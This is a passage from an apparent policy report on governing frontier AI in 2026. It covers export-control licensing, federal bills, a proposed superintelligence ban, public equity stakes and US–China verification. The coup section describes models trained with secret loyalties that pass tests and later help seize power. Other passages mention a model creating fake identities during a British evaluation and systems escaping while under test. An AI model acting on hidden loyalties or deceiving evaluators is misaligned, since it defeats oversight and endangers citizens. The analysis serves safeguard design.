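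CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around such frameworks despite the political turn against regulation, and California's and New York's laws also use them. Their advantages are that a company knows its own models best and that a framework can change as quickly as the technology. But a company can also write a framework that it expects to pass. The European rules will have failed if, after a few years, every developer has an impressive framework and none has ever delayed a model because of one.

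### Licensing by export control

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Trump's June executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the administration has a licensing system in practice.

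Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company transfers a sensitive product or technology to foreigners. The department can impose these controls quickly, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. The controls can also keep a model from American customers, even though they formally cover only foreigners. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, and a company that serves a model to millions of people over the internet can't easily prove that none of them is foreign.

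The case for using this power is that it already exists and can be used within days. No other federal power has made a frontier model unavailable, and a government that had just learned that a model could break into power stations would not want to wait for Congress. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months began to take them seriously in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

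The case against it is that developers can't know in advance what would satisfy the government, because its framework for reviewing models is still secret. A court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. The June withdrawal may have had an excellent security reason, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell a justified order from a punitive one.

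Export controls are also poorly suited to the problem. They were designed to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and a developer could probably keep using a withdrawn model for its own research, at least with American staff. If the danger is that AI accelerates AI research beyond anyone's control, taking the model off the market does little to reduce that danger.

### Three federal bills

Congress could replace this improvised system with a statute, and by December 2026 it had three serious bills to choose from. The oldest began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI yet, but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its provisions on frontier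 models separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Other lawmakers proposed stronger powers at about the same time. A House bill in July would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a full draft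 in December.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs before release | The commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
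| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes, if CAISI decides to set them |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Stage and timing | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Draft. Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

*Comparison based mainly on Hashim and colleagues*

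All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, and think MONITOR's licensing would put the administration's current practice into law. Even a developer that dislikes licensing would be better off, because it could read the rules and challenge a decision.

#### Who should do the testing

Independent organisations can hire quickly and pay more than a government can. But if developers choose and pay their own testers, a tester that finds many problems may lose customers, as credit-rating agencies found before the 2008 financial crisis. Government evaluators don't have that problem, although they may hope for a job at a developer later. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be both faster and more independent than a new private industry.

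The institute also warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If five developers each finish one important model a month, and ten specialists need six weeks to test each one, the government needs roughly 70 specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute already has a larger technical staff than that, so hiring that many is achievable if Congress pays for it. With too few testers, the government would have to delay safe models or approve some that nobody had examined properly.

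The July version of FRONTIER covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed more duties on developers that spend more on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Testers also need to know which harms count. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is low enough to catch a disaster in its early stages, but a gradual loss of control, or a regime that used AI to make itself permanent, might never produce a single incident that meets it.

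#### Limits on the pace of progress

SAFE is the first of these bills to address how fast AI improves. It would let CAISI require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", such as computing power, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, had signed a statement in July asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI progress.

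A limit on inputs is easier to enforce than one on capabilities, but it restrains developers less than it seems to. Suppose CAISI let each developer double its training computation every year. If better algorithms also made each operation three times as productive each year, the developer's effective computation would grow sixfold annually. If AI kept accelerating the search for better algorithms, growth would be even faster. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but it requires a measure that developers can't easily game, which rules out relying on perplexity alone.

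Some lawmakers would therefore start by measuring how far AI systems research and develop their successors by themselves. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as Whitesides's office describes it, would direct CAISI to do this. The bill would restrain nobody, so it should be easier to pass, and the results would help CAISI decide where to set a limit. But measurement could become a reason to postpone the limit.

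#### The 18-month delay

Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If progress continued at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before, and rules designed for the models of early 2027 might be out of date by the time they took effect.

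A delay gives a new regulator time to hire people, write standards and hear objections, and courts can strike down rules that an agency has rushed. In the meantime, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, a power that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls "targeted emergency authority." But officials can only stop a danger they have noticed, and the evaluators who might notice it would probably also start late.

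Congress could shorten the gap without rushing the standards. For example, it could make the White House accord's promises compulsory from the first day, since the companies have already agreed to keep them by January. It could also place evaluators inside the largest developers before there is a formal standard for them to apply. Congress has little time left to pass these bills, because any that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be introduced again.

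### Bans

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit superintelligence and pause work on every AI system trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

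The case for a ban is simplest for those who believe that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Testing a system before release doesn't help if it can already escape during the test, and a fine is useless after extinction. Sanders argues that letting developers continue is irresponsible if their own leaders admit to losing control. A ban also applies equally to every American developer, so none falls behind another by obeying it.

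The drawbacks could be enormous. A pause of unknown length would delay any medical advances that depend on larger models, and developers in other countries would keep working unless their governments agreed to stop too. The bill would require the new department to seek such agreements. Casar told reporters that the pause would not cover all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". The condition for ending the pause is also open to abuse. A president who opposed AI could extend the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, and one who wanted to end it could appoint people who would write weak rules.

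#### Whether anyone could enforce the definition

The bill defines superintelligence as any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The part about human performance depends on which humans and which tasks the department chooses. Suppose an official test has 100 tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 80 of them and the best expert at 30. The model would be illegal if the law meant average adults, but legal if it meant experts. Some models already on sale might well be illegal under the average-adult standard. A developer facing 20 years in prison would want to know which standard applied before training began, and courts tend to reject criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid.

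Nobody can directly test whether a system could destroy humanity, so officials would have to infer it from tests of narrower abilities, such as breaking into networks, copying itself or helping to design a pathogen. The bill partly takes this approach by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Such tests exist, but it is hard to decide what result should trigger a ban. Under a strict reading of "deceive", the bill would ban Claude Mythos 5 because it created fake identities in the British test. A looser reading would leave the decision to whoever ran the department.

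The limit of 10^25 operations is much easier to enforce. A training run of that size would occupy 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a month, which is hard to hide from data centre inspectors. But the limit covers far more than superintelligence. The research organisation Epoch AI had already counted over 30 models of that size by mid-2025, and the limit is a tenth of the one in California's law. The limit would also become less effective over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could train an equally capable model in a month with about 370 of those chips, and inspectors would have to watch many more buildings.

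In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has also put forward a bill against superintelligence. Any British ban would face the same difficulty with definitions, and its reach would be limited. It could bind Google DeepMind's staff in London, but most frontier training happens in American data centres, where British inspectors have no authority. Its main effect might be to commit Britain to a position before it negotiates with other countries.

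A 2025 Senate bill, whose text appears on congress.wiki, called for a federal programme to test advanced systems and for a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Officials would also have prepared options, possibly including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Lawmakers could then have used test results to define superintelligence instead of guessing, but developers would have faced no limit for about a year. A pause on training above a set amount of computation, with a fixed end date, could cover that year, and inspectors could enforce it without an agreed definition of superintelligence.

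## Governments as funders, owners and sharers of the gains

A pause gives researchers more time to work out how to control superintelligence, but they still need funding. Governments can provide it whether or not they restrain developers. They can also build AI themselves, buy stakes in the companies that build it, or tax the profits and distribute the money to citizens. Some of these options would give a government much more power, which is dangerous if its leaders want to escape the control of courts and voters.

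### Paying for safety research and defences

Companies have good commercial reasons to make a chatbot reliable, but much less reason to protect a hospital that isn't a customer or to publish a safety method that rivals could copy for free. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates annual funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment at roughly $100 million in 2025. The National Science Foundation announced the same amount that July for AI research institutes alone. Shulman and Thornley propose that the United States spend about ten times as much on AI safety and governance.

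Fist and colleagues argue that the order in which people invent things matters as much as what they invent. A model that finds software flaws can help either criminals or the people who fix the software, so a government should try to get it to the people fixing the software first. This may be enough in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same abilities as attackers just as quickly. It probably isn't enough in biology, because new vaccines and germ-killing lamps would take longer to deploy than the worst pandemics take to spread. Fist and colleagues would therefore also restrict access to some dangerous tools.

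A government can pay for this work in several ways. One is a grant, where an agency chooses researchers and pays them regardless of what they find. Grants suit open questions, such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, but the process is slow. American researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant, and lead researchers spend almost half their time on the paperwork. Fist and colleagues want agencies to use more fast grants, and more block grants that fund a whole institution.

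In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if somebody makes one that works. In July 2020, for example, the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it. The agreement was part of Operation Warp Speed, a programme that also simplified regulation and helped produce a vaccine in nine months.

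Suppose a tool for repairing hospital software would cost $200 million to develop, has a 40% chance of working, and would earn $300 million from hospitals if it did. A company would expect to earn only $120 million, so it wouldn't try. If the government promised to pay $600 million for a working tool, the company would expect $240 million, enough to justify starting. A $200 million grant would cost the government less on average, but the government would lose the money if it picked the wrong team. So a purchase commitment is better when officials can't tell who will succeed but can easily test the result. Nobody has such a test for whether a superintelligent system is safe, so most research on that problem will need grants.

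Governments can also give researchers computing power. The House Science Committee (2026) lists this among the ideas common to a bipartisan House task force and Trump's AI Action Plan. If an advanced chip costs $2 an hour to rent, running 10,000 of them for a month costs about $14 million, which few universities can afford. A public programme with $100 million could pay for about seven such runs a year and let outsiders repeat a developer's safety experiments. The United States already has a model for sharing public resources in the Genesis Mission, which combines the efforts of companies, universities and national laboratories (Beaumont, 2025). The mission is meant to speed up science, so Congress would have to reserve some of the computing time for safety.

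Government spending on AI safety can displace private spending. If a government spends $100 million and developers respond by cutting their own safety budgets by $60 million, total spending rises by only $40 million. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which speeds up the race between developers. Both problems are smaller for work that developers would never have funded, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens.

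A government can also spend too early. Fist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Verifying all the software in power grids and hospitals would have been extremely expensive in 2025, but better models could suddenly make it cheap. They suggest preparing the purchasing rules now and waiting to buy. In biology, evidence of dangerous abilities in an unreleased model could trigger a rush to stockpile protective equipment. The government would have to hear about that model before its release, so the value of defensive spending depends partly on inspection.

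### One national project, or several

Some people want the state to run AI development itself, mostly for security reasons. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. A congressional commission on China has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

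Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if Western countries combined their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can. The most obvious benefit is that American companies would stop racing each other, though a government could also reduce racing by regulating the companies. Competition sometimes helps safety, because companies look for faults in each other's models.

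China might respond by starting a national project of its own. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect. Replacing five developers with an enmity of 0.5 with two national projects with an enmity of 1 would lower the chance of disaster only from 45% to 42% if all teams knew each other's capabilities, and from 44% to 33% if each knew only its own. So a merger could still help even if it doubled the hostility, but perhaps not by much.

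Pooling computer chips would also speed up the project at first. If four equal developers each quadruple their computing power every year, combining their chips would let them do next year's training run today. The project could spend that extra year on safety. Forethought doubts that it would, because a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the project and shrink its lead.

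The security argument for a single project is also weaker than it looks. One project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government expertise, but it would be a more valuable target. China might try harder to steal its models, or might blockade Taiwan, which makes most AI chips. A government could instead impose strict security standards on several companies, or protect them itself.

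Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would work very closely with one president. The project could promise to sell access widely and submit to outside checks, but it wouldn't need to keep those promises to survive, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses to competitors.

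A project run by several allied states would spread that power more widely. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of notes labelled work in progress, explores this idea. One of the notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English and tentatively finds such a project feasible and desirable. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion, because a project with many governments on its board is harder for any one of them to abuse.

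Forethought has also looked at a precedent in Intelsat, a group of countries that began building a shared network of communications satellites in 1964. Intelsat weighted its members' votes by how much they invested. In a similar AI project, the United States might hold 55% of the votes while major decisions needed 65%. The United States could then block any major decision but would need at least one ally to pass one. The rule would only help while the people running the project's American data centres obeyed it. The votes could matter a great deal. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved quickly enough.

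The table below compares these projects with minority shareholdings, where a government buys part of a company but leaves others to run it.

| | National project | Joint project of allies | Minority shareholdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Ends the race at home, but may worsen the one with China | Members can object to a reckless plan, but China may still race | The race continues |
| Speed | Early gain from pooled chips, then slower decisions | The same gain, but members also have to agree | Little change |
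| Security | Fewer systems to defend, each a bigger target | Staff from many countries to vet | Each company guards its own models |
| Accountability | One government controls everything | Members check each other, but voters have less influence | Companies stay independent, but the state profits from firms it regulates |

A government can take control without full ownership. The Commerce Department owned no shares in Anthropic when it made the company withdraw two models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, and it's usually more useful to ask who can order a company to train, release or withdraw a model.

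### Equity stakes

In June 2026, public ownership of AI companies attracted support from people who rarely agree. Senator Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. President Trump preferred voluntary stakes but said he and Sanders weren't "that far apart" on economics, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI then asked to meet Sanders. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman rejected the 50% figure but wanted to promote the general idea. The Trump administration had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

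By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to the public (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

A 5% stake gives a government very little say in what a company builds. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the concern that it could still create a conflict of interest, since a regulator that delayed a model would lower the value of the government's own shares. But the federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and a 5% share of the rest would add only about four percentage points to its financial interest. The political pressure might grow by more than that, because a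 falling share price usually gets more news coverage than a fall in future tax receipts.

Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may offer shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Critics quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, object that buying into loss-making companies is in effect a government bailout. A gift of shares avoids this at first, but the government might later feel obliged to rescue a company it partly owned.

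Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as money. The president would appoint, and the Senate confirm, a seven-member board to oversee the public's shares. Sanders expects the board to oppose decisions that would put many people out of work, and it could also oppose the reckless release of an AI model. But a president with a compliant Senate could fill the board with loyalists, who would then have half the votes in every large American AI company. Non-voting shares would avoid that danger, but they would not give the public the influence Sanders wants.

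David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). One risk is that investors who lose half their shares may expect to lose more and put their money elsewhere. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics overlook how public stakes benefit civic life.

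Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes waiting until the companies fail financially, then turning them into national laboratories under democratic control. The government would pay less than it would today, but it would also take on the problem that ruined them, since frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months.

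### What a share of the profits would pay

Sanders estimates that his fund would initially pay each American about $1,000 a year. That comes to $330 billion for 330 million people. The bill would let the government spend 5% of the shares' average market value each year, so the shares would have to be worth $6.6 trillion, and the companies' AI businesses twice that. The fund couldn't sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. For the public to receive $330 billion, the companies would have to pay $660 billion in dividends in total. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026)).

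The next table shows what each American would get if AI companies paid out all their profits and the government divided its share equally.

| AI companies' combined yearly profit | Public owns 5% | Public owns 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $15 | $152 |
| $500 billion | $76 | $758 |
| $2 trillion | $303 | $3,030 |
| $10 trillion | $1,515 | $15,152 |

In the last row, profits are about a third of current US GDP. Even then, a 5% stake would not support someone who had lost their job to AI. The stake would work somewhat like insurance, since it would pay most if AI became very profitable, which is also when the most people might be out of work.

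Governments can also share the gains from AI through taxes, without owning shares. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that taxes on AI companies, or a higher tax on capital gains, could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. However, a later government could cut a tax more easily, while a fund that already owns shares would keep receiving dividends. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including those with no investments.

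Alaska offers a precedent, having paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil revenue. But Alaska's fund invests in many industries around the world, while the Sanders fund would hold only AI companies and would shrink if they did badly. A tax might also drive AI companies to relocate, whereas Alaska's oil deposits are fixed in place.

AI companies are more mobile, at least on paper. A developer can transfer the rights to its models to a subsidiary in another country and then pay that subsidiary to use them, so most of its profit appears there. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion and can move 80% of its reported profit to a country that taxes it at 15%. If its home country charges 50%, the developer pays $5 billion in total if it keeps the profit at home and $2.2 billion if it moves it. It therefore moves the profit, and the home country collects only $1 billion.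 A 20% tax would have raised $2 billion if the profit had stayed at home.

A one-time tax on shares is harder to avoid because the company has already built up its value. The Sanders bill also has rules against moving offshore. Neither the tax nor these rules would stop founders from starting the next company abroad. Data centres, experienced staff and customers are harder to move than profits, so the United States, which has most of them, can charge more than a small country. A country without a frontier developer can tax AI sales to its own residents, but it can't take shares in a foreign company. To charge much more, countries would need to agree on a minimum tax.

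A national fund also leaves out most of the people who bear the risk. The village girl in Bostrom and colleagues' example would get nothing from an American dividend. If the public's half of a $2 trillion profit were split among all 8 billion people instead, each would receive $125. That would matter far more to her than to most Americans, but American voters would each have to give up about $3,000.

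### When the government is the danger

In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines how AI could remove the obstacle that such refusals pose to a coup.

The simplest way is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey their leader. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, each with a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is less than 3%. Ten copies of the same AI model would probably all make the same decision, so a leader who could get one to obey could get all ten.

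Someone who controls a model's training could also give it a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests and everyday use, then help that person seize power when the chance came. If the government used it to train later models, they might inherit the loyalty. A small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design, while everyone who might resist had weaker ones. Company executives as well as heads of state could do both of these things.

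A government could also escape the checks on its power more slowly. It could use AI to watch journalists and opposition politicians, find something to charge them with, and keep holding elections that it was increasingly sure to win. Fist and colleagues point to China's AI-assisted mass surveillance as a warning. The American government's retaliation against Anthropic did not require AI, but if the government had controlled every frontier developer, Anthropic could not have sued it.

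Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several safeguards:

- Developers and governments should set clear rules for how officials may use AI, and train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the people in charge of them.
- Independent experts should check models for secret loyalties, and strong security should prevent anyone from changing a model unnoticed.
- Several companies and branches of government should have access to powerful AI, so that no small group has a monopoly on it.
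- Armed forces should buy AI from more than one developer.

The first of these safeguards is the most likely to meet resistance. The Pentagon, which would not accept Anthropic's two limits, would presumably also object to a model that could refuse orders. Congress could reduce the conflict by listing a few orders that military AI must refuse, such as orders to use force against legislators or stop an election. Checks for secret loyalties could miss a well-hidden one. Spreading access works even if the other safeguards fail, but it makes misuse by criminals more likely, so it is better suited to models that help people investigate or plan than to models that help them design a pathogen.

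Defenders of public control reply that private companies concentrate power too. Nobody elected Altman or Amodei, and Sanders complains that AI companies can spend money against their political opponents. A company with AI years ahead of everyone else's might be able to ignore a government. Public control would then be an improvement in a country with working courts and elections, because citizens would have some way to remove whoever was in charge.

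When several developers have similar capabilities, as in 2026, the case for keeping them separate is stronger. Each has a reason to expose the others' abuses, and the government can inspect all of them without running any of them. Nationalising them would end that rivalry and put the same officials in charge of both building the AI and checking it. Without nationalising them, a government can still fund safety research, tax profits and own non-voting shares, because none of these gives it control of the models.

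## Agreements between governments

A government can inspect, restrain or own only the developers within its reach. Opponents of domestic limits therefore argue that developers elsewhere will carry on, so the country would give up its lead without making the world safer. This is probably the most common argument against restraint, and people in both leading AI powers make it. In September 2026, Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

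The objection is sometimes right, depending mainly on how dangerous racing is and whether each side could catch the other cheating.

### A two-country model

Suppose two equally capable countries each choose whether to race toward more powerful AI or hold back. The numbers in this example are made up. If only one country races, it gains 30 points from its lead and the other loses 50, on the assumption that governments fear falling behind more than they value getting ahead. Each country would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe. If each country that races adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, its decision to race lowers each country's expected score by 20 points.

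| What happens | Each racer adds 2% | Each racer adds 4% | Each racer adds 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| Only B races | −70 | −90 | −110 |
| Both race | −40 | −80 | −120 |

*Average payoff to country A, in points*

At 2%, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −40 instead of −70 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get −40, although each would get 0 if both held back. In this case the objection to restraint at home is correct, and a promise from B doesn't change that.

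At 4%, A should do whatever B does. Restraint is stable once both countries adopt it, and so is racing. A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to hold back too.

At 6%, A should hold back even if B races, because racing too would add 60 points of expected harm to avoid a loss of only 50. The objection is then wrong even if the other side will not stop.

Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk. If the true risk is 6% but both governments believe it is 2%, they will race and get a payoff of −120. Better evidence that both sides trust could therefore achieve as much as a treaty.

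Verification matters most in the 2% case. Suppose the two countries sign a treaty that lets each resume racing if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 10 points if it escapes notice and −40 if it is caught early and sets off a race. If inspectors catch cheats with probability *d*, cheating is worth 10 − 50*d* points on average, which is negative when *d* is above 20%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they miss most violations, as long as they find the rest before the cheat has built up a lead. They also have to avoid false alarms, because with a 5% chance of a false accusation each year, there is a 40% chance that at least one will threaten the treaty within ten years.

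The model leaves out that the United States is ahead. A freeze would preserve that lead, which gives China a reason to refuse a freeze. Inspections would also reveal how far along each side was, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge makes racing more dangerous.

### What inspectors could check

Tracking chips is a good place to start, because only a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, can make the most advanced ones. Governments could keep a register of each chip's movement from the factory to a data centre. Large data centres are hard to hide, because their power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. A training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 250,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for four months. They would draw roughly 350 megawatts, as much as a quarter of a million American homes.

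Inside the building, inspectors could compare the chips' activity records with what the developer had declared. They could then ask the developer to repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the training to check that the records were genuine. They could do all this without taking away a copy of the model.

Other things would be much harder to verify:

- **Who is using a chip.** Companies can rent computing power from another country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.
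- **Better algorithms.** These weaken any limit on computing power, and a researcher can carry one across a border without anyone noticing.
- **Finished models.** A thief can copy one onto a few drives. From outside, a model doing secret AI research looks much like a model serving customers.
- **Military sites.** Neither country is likely to open these to the other's inspectors.

An agreement based on chips would work for only a few years, and American export controls could shorten that period. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If China catches up, a register of foreign-made chips would miss most of its chips.

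### The ozone precedent

Shulman and Thornley's model for sharing costs is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The protocol at first required rich countries to cut their CFC use by half, and later amendments required a full phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

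Conditions were unusually favourable for the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies could expect to sell the substitutes too. Members of the protocol stopped importing CFCs from countries outside it, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and later received money from a fund.

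The United States also had a strong reason to act alone. In 1988, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would eventually bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought about $1.4 trillion in benefits. This puts the United States in the 6% column of the two-country model, where restraint is worthwhile whatever the other side does. It had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the protocol.

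| Condition | CFCs | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A handful of chemical companies | Met for now, with about five frontier developers in the United States and few makers of advanced chips |
| Available substitutes | Other chemicals could do most of the same jobs | Mostly unmet. A narrow model can help discover drugs, but nothing replaces a military lead |
| Trade penalties | Members stopped buying from outsiders | Partly met. Members could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, but customs officers can't stop a file |
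| Restraint that pays even alone | Yes, by a wide margin | Probably met for safety research, disputed for a slowdown |
| Detectable cheating | Air samples reveal emissions | Partly met, for large training runs |

The Montreal Protocol recovered from a serious violation partly because scientists could detect it by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Air sampling can't detect AI training, so an AI agreement would need inspectors or equipment on site, which governments find harder to accept.

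Not all the substitutes for CFCs were ready in advance, which is encouraging for AI. DuPont stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected regulation, and resumed in 1986. A credible prospect of limits might similarly lead AI developers to invest more in models that people can reliably control. But a safer model would still have to be nearly as useful as a dangerous one, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

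### Where talks stood in early December 2026

None of the main international efforts yet limits how capable an AI system can be.

| Effort | What is binding | Who has agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Nothing | Britain, which proposed it | A text, standards and American support |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing | UN members, who created both | Any power to inspect or restrain |
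| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No legal duties, only political promises | Both presidents | Definitions, triggers and inspections |
| China's draft export controls | Advance registration now, licences once the list is final | China alone | Limits on development inside China |

#### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

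Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the institute is right, the first guardrail may require something that no developer yet knows how to do.

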